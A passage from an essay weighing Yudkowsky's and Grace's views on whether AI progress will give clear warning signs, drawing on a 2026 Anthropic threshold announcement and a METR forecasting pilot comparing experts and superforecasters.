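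Yudkowsky thinks AI progress gives only ambiguous warning signs, like smoke without a fire alarm. When a computer masters a task that had seemed to require general intelligence, people can reasonably conclude that the task was easier than they thought, as many did after a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997. Even experts close to a breakthrough may not see it coming. In 1901, Wilbur Wright thought powered flight was 50 years away, but he and his brother achieved it two years later.

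Grace replies that fire alarms don't work this way. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed in their seats even though a fire alarm was ringing. Grace agrees that embarrassment makes groups too cautious about showing fear, but thinks it slows their response without stopping it. Evidence accumulates, discussion spreads, and a few people risk embarrassment early, which makes it easier for others to follow. Society came to take the ozone hole and nuclear weapons seriously without any single moment that made concern acceptable.

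A commenter on Grace's essay *Beyond fire alarms* objected that the rarity of such alarms is the problem. Shared signals are hard to set up, so they don't exist for most risks, and the commenter saw the response to COVID-19 as evidence of how badly societies coordinate without them. Grace's gradual process may work for slow problems but be too slow for a takeoff. If progress becomes five times faster and reaching agreement takes two years, what used to be ten years of progress could happen in that time.

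The events of 2026 support part of each view. Anthropic had written down a threshold in advance, and in November it announced that it had met the threshold. This was the kind of public signal Yudkowsky thought would never come, although it concerned the speed of progress and not the arrival of AGI. People immediately disputed what had caused the acceleration, as Yudkowsky would have expected. But they disagreed about whether AI accounted for most of a doubling or less than half of it, which is a much narrower question than whether AI could speed up its own development at all.

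METR's pilot suggests that people can settle some disputes in advance by naming the evidence that would change their minds. The experts' median forecast began at 20 per cent and the superforecasters' at 8 per cent. When METR asked them to suppose that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the experts' median rose to 20.5 per cent and the superforecasters' to 18 per cent. Seeing AI do this would therefore sway sceptics more than people who were already worried.

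Agreeing about the speed of progress would not make people agree about what to do. Before either group considered any acceleration, the experts' median probability was above 18 per cent for each of four extreme outcomes, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a doubling of world energy use in a year, while the superforecasters' median was below 0.5 per cent. Both groups raised their estimates when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap between them remained. Two people could therefore accept the same alarm, with the same false-alarm rate, and still choose very different values of *q*.
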